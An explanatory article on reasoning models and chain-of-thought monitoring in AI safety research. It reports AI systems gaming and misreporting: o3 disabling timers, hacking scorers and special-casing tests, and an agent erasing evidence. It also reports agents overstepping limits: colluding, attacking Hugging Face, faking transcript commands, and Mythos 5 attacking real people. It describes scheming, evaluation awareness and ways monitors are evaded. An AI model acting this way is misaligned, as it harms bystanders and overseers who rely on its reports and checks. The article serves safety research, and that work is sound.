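# Reasoning Models and Readable Chain of Thought: How They Changed AI Safety Research and Whether the Change Will Last

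## What a reasoning model is and why it writes out its thinking

A reasoning model is a large language model trained by reinforcement learning to write extended reasoning before it answers a question or takes an action. This reasoning is called its chain of thought (CoT), and is separate from the final answer and any actions. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the network) anyone can download. The method has since become standard. Anthropic says that reasoning is always on in its Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models of late 2026, and that the amount varies with the task.

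Most of this reasoning is in ordinary language, so a person or a second model can read it and may find, for example, a plan to cheat on a test, sometimes before the model has acted on it. The chain of thought exists because of a limit in how the network computes and because training rewards whatever gets past that limit, not because anyone invented it for monitoring. How much trust the text deserves depends a good deal on both causes.

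### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings such as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Its only output is the probability, for each token in its vocabulary, that the token comes next in the text. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes.

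Nearly all leading models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the design layer by layer. The network first turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The resulting vectors pass through a stack of layers, where each layer has the same structure but its own parameters. Each layer begins with attention, which lets a position gather information from the vectors at its own and all earlier positions. The network scores how relevant each of those positions is, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix to the current vector. A feed-forward step then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into probabilities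 for the next token.

Inside the network, results can pass to higher layers and later tokens, but never to lower layers. At layer 41, for example, a position can use what layer 40 computed at any earlier position. It cannot use what layer 60 computed there, even though that result already exists, because the design has no such connection. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, concludes that a result from a high layer can return to the bottom layer only as a written token.

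This limits serial depth, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another because each uses the result of the one before. If a model with 100 layers answers a question directly, the first token of the answer comes from a chain of at most 100 layers. A longer question adds parallel computation but doesn't make this chain longer. If the model first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, each token is the output of one pass and an input to the next, so the chain can run through 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 layers, plus another 100 for the pass that begins the answer. The longest possible chain is then about a thousand times longer, and it passes through readable text 1,000 times.

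Each written token carries very little information into the next pass, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, while the vectors inside the network hold thousands of numbers. But later positions can also attend to the vectors that the network computed at earlier ones, so they can use a fair amount of work that was never written down, as long as no single chain of that work runs through more than 100 layers.

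Counting layers is a rough measure, since a layer is not one step. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead uses a measure from complexity theory, the depth of the shallowest circuit of simple operations that computes the same function as the network. Adding up *n* numbers, for example, takes about log₂ *n* rounds, because the circuit can add them in pairs. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the paper's upper bounds are 4,490 steps for the smallest model measured (1 billion parameters) and 11,662 for the largest (27 billion), so the bound is less than three times as high for a model 27 times the size.

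*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that depth in open-weight models closely follows the number of layers and has risen little in recent years. No open reasoning model exceeds 17,000 steps by its count. The evidence for closed models is more limited. The paper quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4 (2023). If that is right, developers have gained most of their extra serial computation since GPT-4 by having models write more. Looped designs, which run the same layers several times per token, would add serial computation without requiring more text.

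### What a written step adds

Li and colleagues proved that writing out intermediate steps can let a transformer solve problems it could not solve by answering directly. A transformer with fixed depth and numerical precision that answers directly can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which are roughly those that a circuit of constant depth can solve however long the input grows. If the same transformer can write *T* steps before answering, it can compute anything that a Boolean circuit of *T* gates can compute. Roughly, each token can record the output of one gate for later gates to use.

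They also trained transformers on four tasks to test the theory. Modular addition splits easily into parallel parts, and a single layer is enough for its simplest form. The other three tasks appear to be inherently serial. Composing permutations, for example, is like tracking where five cups end up after repeated shuffles. On the serial tasks, models without a chain of thought needed a very large number of layers or failed outright. With a chain of thought, they succeeded once the number of layers passed a small threshold.

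A few written steps are not enough for long problems. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a chain of thought adds little computational power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds substantial power on sequential problems.

These results concern what a model could compute under some setting of its weights as inputs grow without limit, and parts of the comparison rest on unproved conjectures that complexity theorists widely believe. They do not establish how difficult a task must be before a particular 100-layer model has to write out its reasoning. A model can do many useful tasks in a single pass, but may still reason in text on those tasks because it tends to. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from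 the propensity to do so, and regard only the necessity as a robust basis for oversight.

No theorem requires the written steps to be legible. A network could in principle use the word "apple" to store an intermediate sum. Models mostly don't do this because of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict human text. After pretraining, a model uses words more or less as people do, and its written reasoning starts from the same habits. The architecture explains only why the model writes out steps at all. Later training could therefore make the steps less readable without removing the reason for writing them.

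### From prompting to training

Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before a question, each showing the intermediate steps. One test problem concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the steps, it correctly wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On a standard set of school word problems, the technique raised the success rate of Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, from 18% to 57%. The gain appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more; smaller ones wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Problems that take a single step showed little or no gain, as one would expect if the benefit comes from combining steps.

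One of Wei and colleagues' controls bears on the argument from depth. They prompted a model to write dots instead of its reasoning, one for each character in the equation it needed. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. Dots give the network extra positions to compute at, but each dot is the same whatever the network has worked out, so it brings hardly any intermediate result back to the bottom layer. The test isn't decisive, because nobody had trained the model to use dots. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. When the researchers read 50 chains of thought that had ended in correct answers, they found the logic sound in all but two.

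Later that year, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) showed that models could be prompted to reason without the examples. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" led them to write out their reasoning and considerably raised their scores on arithmetic and symbolic puzzles.

Prompted reasoning had an important weakness as evidence about a model. Developers had trained these models to produce text that people like, and this training also pushed the chain of thought to look helpful and harmless. The models also hadn't learned through practice which habits of reasoning lead to right answers, so they reasoned in the style of explanations they had seen.

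OpenAI changed that with o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a model that learned through reinforcement learning to break problems down, notice its mistakes and switch to another approach when one fails. On the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, it solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, against 12% for GPT-4o, the company's previous model. Accuracy rose with the amount of training and also with the time the model spent reasoning on each problem, which gave developers a second way to use computing power to improve performance. OpenAI published results and sample chains of thought but not the algorithm.

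### How training on outcomes works

Four months later, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the first detailed training recipe for a reasoning model from a leading developer in *DeepSeek-R1*, which described two models. To train R1-Zero, the simpler of the two, they applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no human-written examples of reasoning. They gave the model a short template for putting its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, but didn't specify what the reasoning should contain.

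In each training cycle, the current model makes 16 separate attempts at a question, which differ because the software picks tokens partly at random. A program then grades each attempt. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one, and for programming, it compiles the code and runs it against test cases. Attempts that use the markers properly earn a second reward of equal weight. Guo and colleagues chose not to use a neural network to grade these tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders in long training runs, which is a form of reward hacking.

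The grades then have to become a signal that says which attempts to encourage. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with its siblings:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model makes 8 attempts, of which 2 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. A correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and an incorrect one (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The same arithmetic for other success rates shows how the signal adapts to difficulty:

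| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. If all 8 attempts at a question succeed or all 8 fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

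In the last step of the cycle, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. A cap limits how much a single update can gain by shifting the probabilities, and a small penalty helps keep the model close to a reference copy of itself. Each update of R1-Zero used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million graded attempts over 10,400 updates.

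R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought also grew steadily longer, though the reward had no term for length. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent as the model went back over its earlier steps. The argument from depth predicts the growth in length, but the experiment doesn't isolate depth as the cause. Guo and colleagues note that the pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models, so the base model could already produce plausible attempts for the training to select from. This also helps explain why the chains of thought were still mostly recognizable human language.

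### Why developers leave the reasoning ungraded

This kind of training is outcome-based, meaning that it rewards the final result without grading the reasoning that led to it or teaching the model how its reasoning should look. It still affects the reasoning. In the example above, the +1.73 applies to every token of a correct attempt, including false starts, so the model learns to write whatever tends to come before right answers.

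Suppose two attempts at a programming task both pass the tests, but one includes the remark that the tests check only a single case, so a fake solution will do. Both earn the same reward, so training gives the model no direct reason to leave the remark out. If a grader marked down such remarks, the easiest way for the model to raise its score might be to drop the remark and keep the fake solution. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as the basis of the company's approach, which is to scale up the optimization of outcomes without supervising the chain of thought, so that the model has no direct incentive to conceal a misaligned aim there. Korbak and colleagues compare the ungraded chain of thought to the network's internal activations, which training also shapes only through their effect on the result. The chain of thought may contain things that training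 would punish in an answer.

Nothing in the reward favors legible reasoning either, and R1-Zero's was often hard to read and switched between English and Chinese mid-thought. For R1, the model meant for the public, DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning and then added a reward for the share of words in the target language. The language reward slightly reduced performance. In a later stage, a learned safety grader scored the entire response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness grader scored only the final summary. So the chain of thought in R1, the best-documented reasoning model, was under some direct pressure to look acceptable.

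OpenAI's own account also contains a tension. Its o1 post says that the company cannot train policy compliance onto the chain of thought if monitoring is to work, but it also reports good results from teaching the model safety rules and how to reason about them. Two years later, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had tried hard to keep to the rule but that the boundary is blurring, because models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges. "Ungraded" is best taken as a matter of degree, and outsiders can seldom tell how much grading a given model's chain of thought has received.

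### Who sees the raw text

Users of the leading closed models do not see the chain of thought. With o1, OpenAI showed a model-written summary instead, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep monitoring possible. The company did not want to show customers unaligned reasoning, and if they could read the raw text, it would come under pressure to make it presentable. Pachocki says a secondary motive was to stop rivals from training their own models on the reasoning. Hiding it annoyed developers from the start. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, complained that customers pay for reasoning tokens they cannot see.

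Anthropic has also moved toward withholding its models' full reasoning. According to its *extended thinking* page, Claude 4 models return a summary of their reasoning, which the company says prevents misuse, but customers are charged for the full reasoning. With Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the software interface never returns the raw chain of thought, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*. It provides a readable summary on request, and summaries are off by default on Anthropic's newer models. By contrast, anyone with enough hardware can run R1 and read every token.

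Researchers outside the companies can therefore study raw reasoning freely in open-weight models, but need the developers' permission to study it in closed ones. For some purposes a summary is a poor substitute, because a second model writes it and may leave out an odd phrase or a passing admission. Korbak and colleagues considered recommending that developers show the reasoning to users, who could then report problems, but declined to advise either way. They worried that publicity would create legal and reputational pressure to train the text to look safe. That is a real drawback of openness, but when the text is hidden, outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's account of what it contains.

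## How readable reasoning changed what safety researchers study

Before reasoning models, a researcher who wanted to know why a language model had done something could look at its outputs or its internal activations. Outputs are easy to read but reveal little about motive. A model that writes code with a security hole may have made a mistake or planted the hole on purpose, and the code can be identical in both cases. Activations contain whatever the network is computing, but as long lists of numbers. Korbak and colleagues judged in 2025 that turning activations into reliable tools for overseeing agents would take further breakthroughs. Researchers could also ask the model to explain itself, but training had shaped that explanation, like any other answer, to please the reader.

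A reasoning model also writes a transcript of plans, doubts and stated reasons before it acts, and partly relies on that transcript when acting. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, attributed this to luck. Ten years earlier, researchers had expected capable agents to be networks that reasoned in vectors, so that people could judge them by their behavior but not see their goals or plans.

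*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterward. The transcript is useful for all three. Monitoring has received the most attention, but written reasoning has arguably changed audits and investigations just as much.

### The case for reading the chain of thought

In a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, Korbak and colleagues proposed that developers run automated monitors over the chain of thought. When a monitor flags something suspicious, the developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. They argued that this can work because models need to think out loud for some tasks and tend to do so even when they don't need to.

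The argument from necessity starts with the most serious harms. A model probably has to plan ahead and avoid detection to copy its own weights out of a company's servers or sabotage its developer's research. Such planning needs working memory. For long chains of steps, a transformer has to use its written text as that memory, and people can read the text by default. Korbak and colleagues call this combination the externalized reasoning property.

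The argument can fail in two ways. Korbak and colleagues consider it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, and they expect that some won't, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. An agent that already has full control of a hospital's database needs no elaborate plan to erase it. The property also guarantees only that some of the reasoning is in the text, and the incriminating part may be missing. An agent might write 20,000 tokens to work out how a large program functions and then plant a subtle flaw in it. It may be unable to do the analysis without writing it out, but it might decide to plant the flaw in a single forward pass.

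The argument from propensity is based on observation. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training tasks, and one wrote that it was transferring money because a website had told it to. Korbak said in the talk that models often failed to keep a piece of information out of their reasoning even when told to. But a habit can change from one model to the next. The position paper acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the early success of monitoring came from necessity and how much from habit. That success is therefore weak evidence about models that have a reason to hide something.

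For the same reason, a clean transcript is weaker evidence than an incriminating one. If a task is easy enough for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, the chain of thought can look harmless even if the activations contain harmful reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn against a false sense of safety and present monitoring as an addition to other methods.

They asked developers to build standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany new models), and weigh those results when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during a training run, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version of the model. A developer that chose an architecture without readable reasoning should at least document the decision. But they didn't ask for a firm promise to leave the chain of thought alone. Grading the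 reasoning might make models reason more safely, and if it greatly improved alignment while reducing monitorability only slightly, developers could be right to do it. This position is reasonable, but it leaves the judgment to companies that also gain from faster and cheaper reasoning.

The recommendations had some effect. By November 2025, according to Korbak, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were discussing monitorability in their system cards. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called for research and standards in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), but allowed that grading the reasoning might turn out to be the right approach even if it made models harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, began tracking the properties that make monitoring possible. Taylor,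 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening.

### Reading motives in alignment tests

In a typical alignment test, researchers put a model in a situation where it could gain by misbehaving and see what it does. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, ran a large study of this kind to look for scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) explains that they used covert actions as a stand-in for scheming, defining them as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

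To reduce covert behavior, the researchers then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short list of principles, beginning with a ban on covert actions and strategic deception, and to reason about those principles before acting. They tested whether the training generalized by using 26 evaluations that different researchers had built separately, with more than 180 environments in all. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, deception fell by a much smaller proportion, from 31.4% to 14.2%, though OpenAI measured it differently and cautions against a direct comparison.

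A thirtyfold drop could mean that the training removed the tendency or that it taught the models to conceal it, and the scores would look the same either way. To find out more, the researchers read the chains of thought, with OpenAI giving Apollo limited access to the raw text of both models for the project. The models often reasoned about whether they were being tested. Covert actions became more frequent when the researchers removed this reasoning from the chain of thought and rarer when they inserted it.

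This result is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the text and the behavior changed with it. It also makes the headline figures harder to interpret. Models reasoned more often about being tested after the anti-scheming training, so some of the fall in covert actions may reflect models getting better at spotting tests. Ordinary capability training also increased this awareness, which suggests that the problem would have grown even without anti-scheming training.

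Researchers can read a model's motives in its chain of thought only if nobody has put pressure on that reasoning to look good, as OpenAI acknowledges. The anti-scheming training makes this condition harder to meet, much as teaching safety rules to o1 did. After the training, the models quote the principles in their reasoning, and researchers can't easily tell whether a quoted principle guided the action or the model just learned to recite it before acting.

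### Models that reason about the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness that a model voices in its reasoning or answer from awareness that is detectable only inside the network. Researchers can find the voiced kind by reading, and there was a lot of it by late 2026. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

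Rates this high depend on the kind of test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models by giving them cues about a preference, either in the user's message or through a tool. Voiced awareness stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of the models. It averaged 2.7% when the cue came from the user and 0.9% when it came through a tool. The study also used a stricter standard, counting only reasoning that treated the exchange as an evaluation and not a genuine task, whereas Mythos 5.2's reasoning counted if it only considered the possibility.

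Anthropic also looks for unvoiced awareness of being tested. For each transcript in its automated behavioral audits, an investigator uses interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores from 1 to 10 how strongly that awareness shaped the model's behavior. As cheema reports, Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable to UK AISI's 96%, because the scenarios differ and Anthropic's threshold requires a link to a concrete choice.

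Neither number measures what the model would have done if it had believed the situation was real. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behavior. OpenAI and Apollo's experiment with edited reasoning is one way to get such an estimate, but it works only when the model puts its awareness into words, where researchers can find and delete it. Researchers can also intervene on activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues in which doing so made a model behave more as it would in ordinary use.

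Models' written remarks that they are being tested have already changed what people are willing to conclude from the tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model made such remarks so often that the evaluator no longer trusted its own tests. If the model had recognized the tests just as often without writing so, the evaluator would probably have given it a misleading assessment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, stress that current models still give researchers a chance to study the problem directly. That chance may be easy to lose, since OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网.

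### Reconstructing an incident from the agents' reasoning

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and about 700 joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later invited three outside investigators for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long, and on 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board.

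The reasoning was especially valuable for establishing why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They did it mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer they had reached by another route. Without the reasoning, they would have appeared to be after the answers, because the site was full of test data, but they had already worked out how to generate the answers themselves.

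Their belief was false, because OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts. The agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they had. An investigator without access to the reasoning or the messages would have seen days of elaborate, risky work with no obvious point. The messages alone would have partly explained it, since the agents discussed the scorer there too. The private reasoning also showed that agents knew the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

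The reasoning even exposed errors in the record of what the agents had done. Some agents developed a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one case, the transcript shows a command that should have printed REAL, but the output reads SPOOFTEST, and in its next piece of reasoning the agent notes with excitement that the trick worked. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of faked commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In these places the reasoning was a better guide than the log of actions, which investigators usually treat as firmer evidence than anything a model writes about itself.

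At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Where the investigators saw a motive, the agents wanted to trick the automated scorer, not people. The agents showed no such interest in altering their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript would have read those too. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged at all. The reasoning was informative partly because the agents did not act as if they had to hide it, and other agents may be more careful.

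Three people couldn't read that much text in six days, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could but had to rely largely on the agents, which they found made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. All the faked commands they found were small, obvious tests, so they may have missed subtler ones.

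A second incident that month showed why investigators shouldn't accept a model's stated reasons without checking them. During a hacking test at UK AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets people through software they depend on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put the model in simulated copies of the situation. It frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

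Someone who believed the reasoning would have thought the attack was an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. There is better evidence for the motive in the Hugging Face case, because the agents' behavior fits it. The agent that directed much of the group's work on cheating seemed to lose interest in the attack once others found no connection between Hugging Face and the programs in its test.

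Older kinds of evidence are still important. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts for cases where its models had broken into outside systems. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

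### What would make this a paradigm shift

Korbak and colleagues use the word "paradigm" for ways of training models. In the earlier paradigm, developers pretrained a model and then refined it with human ratings, so nearly all of its training signal came from data that people had written or judged. Outcome-based reinforcement learning, which reasoning models rely on heavily, makes training less dependent on human text. Whether safety research has had its own paradigm shift is a separate question. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who popularized the phrase, used it for a change in the problems a field works on and in what it accepts as a solution. For safety research, that would mean a new object of study, new measurements, and failures that earlier researchers had no reason to look for.

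Researchers had been reading prompted chains of thought since 2022. With reasoning models, the model came to depend on this text for its hardest work, and developers try, with mixed success, not to grade it during training. Without those two features, a chain of thought would be just another output, and a test of a model's motives like OpenAI and Apollo's would have little basis.

The case is stronger for measurement. By 2023 researchers were testing whether a chain of thought reflected the real causes of an answer, but mostly on simple questions. The position paper called for a wider set of tests, covering how clear the text is, how much a model can do without it, whether changing it changes the result, and how often a monitor catches an agent misbehaving. *Monitoring Monitorability* has since proposed a metric and three types of evaluation. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability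 broadly, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Written reasoning is one source of such evidence, so the concept would still apply even if the text became useless.

Some failures are new because they can arise only when people rely on a model's written reasoning. A model may learn to carry out a plan without mentioning it in its reasoning, or its reasoning may drift into shorthand that people can't read. Other failures are older and don't require written reasoning. Machine learning systems exploited badly designed rewards long before they reasoned at length, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

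Much of the technology has stayed the same. Developers still pretrain transformers and refine them with reinforcement learning, which they already used with human ratings before o1. Researchers still run behavioral tests and study activations, and they worried about hidden goals well before any model could write down a plan. A skeptic could therefore say that reasoning models gave an existing field a better instrument. That description fits better if the new training mostly revealed what models were already inclined to do than if it also made them more inclined to cheat.

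## Reward hacking in models trained to reason

Since 2025, researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence on whether the new training made models more inclined to cheat. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that a task's designers did not intend. Some researchers call this specification gaming and keep "reward hacking" for cheating during training, because a finished model earns no reward for its test score. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) links the two by treating cheating on a test as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training, presumably on similar tasks.

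### How training turns a loophole into a habit

Outcome-based reinforcement learning raises a measured score, and the score only approximates what the developers want. Suppose a model has to write a function that adds up the even numbers in a list. Four tests check the function, and the reward is 1 if all four pass and 0 otherwise. Whoever wrote the tests made a mistake in the last one, which expects 5 for the list [2, 2] when the correct sum is 4. A correct function fails that test and earns 0. This one earns 1:

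```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    if numbers == [2, 2]:
        return 5
    return sum(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)
```

The second line is a special case. It recognizes the input of one test and returns whatever that test expects.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at this problem, and DeepSeek's formula compares each attempt with the rest of the group. If 15 attempts are honest and one special-cases the test, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The cheating attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625) ÷ 0.242 ≈ +3.87, and each honest one gets −0.26. The model then becomes a little more likely to special-case tests on similar problems. If 15 of the 16 attempts eventually do so, the one remaining honest attempt gets −3.87. The algorithm never distinguishes a correct function from a nonsensical one, because both earn 0.

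Reward hacking can happen even when the tests are correct. If a problem is too hard for the model, it can write a function that stores the four expected outputs, which passes all four tests without solving the problem. Hidden tests with other inputs would catch this, but a model could still exploit whatever those tests don't cover.

If only the final answer counts, a model that admits defeat earns 0, the same as for a wrong answer, so guessing and checking is always at least as good as giving up. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers the conjecture that this may be why models guess at answers to science questions and check the guesses instead of deriving a result. The paper leaves the training experiment that would test this to others.

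Training can reinforce a hack only after the model has tried it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a set of experiments on small open models, only two of eight models learned to exploit a loophole during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned models on data containing the hack before starting reinforcement learning. Most of those with 7 or 8 billion parameters still started with a hacking rate near zero, but they were exploiting the loophole within 100 training steps, and two of them ended above 96%. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to exploit it. A flawed reward can therefore cause no visible harm for a long time, until a more capable model finds the hack or training on another model's outputs introduces it.

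### Cheating by models that understand the task

Reward hacking is much older than reasoning models. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets reappeared and circled there, collecting points without finishing the race. METR notes that the agent didn't know what the objects in the game stood for or how people meant the game to be played, so it couldn't have known it was cheating.

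OpenAI's o3 could describe the difference between what the user wanted and what the scorer measured. On one of METR's tasks, it had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the scorer compared its output with a known correct answer. o3 wrote code that disabled the function the scorer relied on to measure the time, then searched the scorer's memory for the correct answer and returned it. On another task, it redefined "equals" so that every comparison with the right answer came out true. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the first task followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

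The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the type of task. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of harder problems in AI research engineering. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have prompted the model to try. The difficulty of the tasks and the different software around the model may also have contributed. METR found these cases by using a crude monitor and inspecting unusually high scores, and thinks its counts are probably too low.

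METR tested whether instructions could stop o3 from reward hacking by adding different ones to a single task and running it 20 times with each. Telling the model not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs. Human testers had a cash incentive to score well on METR's tasks, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

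Not every hack involves this much awareness. On some tasks, o3 consistently maintained that its shortcut was what the user wanted. In the tests reported in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), models often treated exploits as ordinary efficiency. In one case, DeepSeek's R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a machine learning model. It read the program that would check its submission, saw that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file and invented accuracy figures. In its reasoning, it described this as prioritizing a valid submission when time was short.

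A confession after the fact also shows only that a model can recognize cheating when asked about it. Reasoning from before the act is better evidence that the model knew at the time. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* includes raw chains of thought in which a model asked itself whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Attempts to cover up an act also suggest that the model knew. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR found in a later review that an internal OpenAI model had ignored an instruction to use certain software and then inserted code to erase the evidence.

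### When hacking spreads to other behavior

A model that learns to cheat in training may also learn something more general, which is a larger worry than the nuisance of faked test results to its users. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about a few specific hacks, either by training it on documents that described them or by mentioning them in the prompt. One hack ends the program with a success code before any test can fail. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing tasks they knew were open to these hacks.

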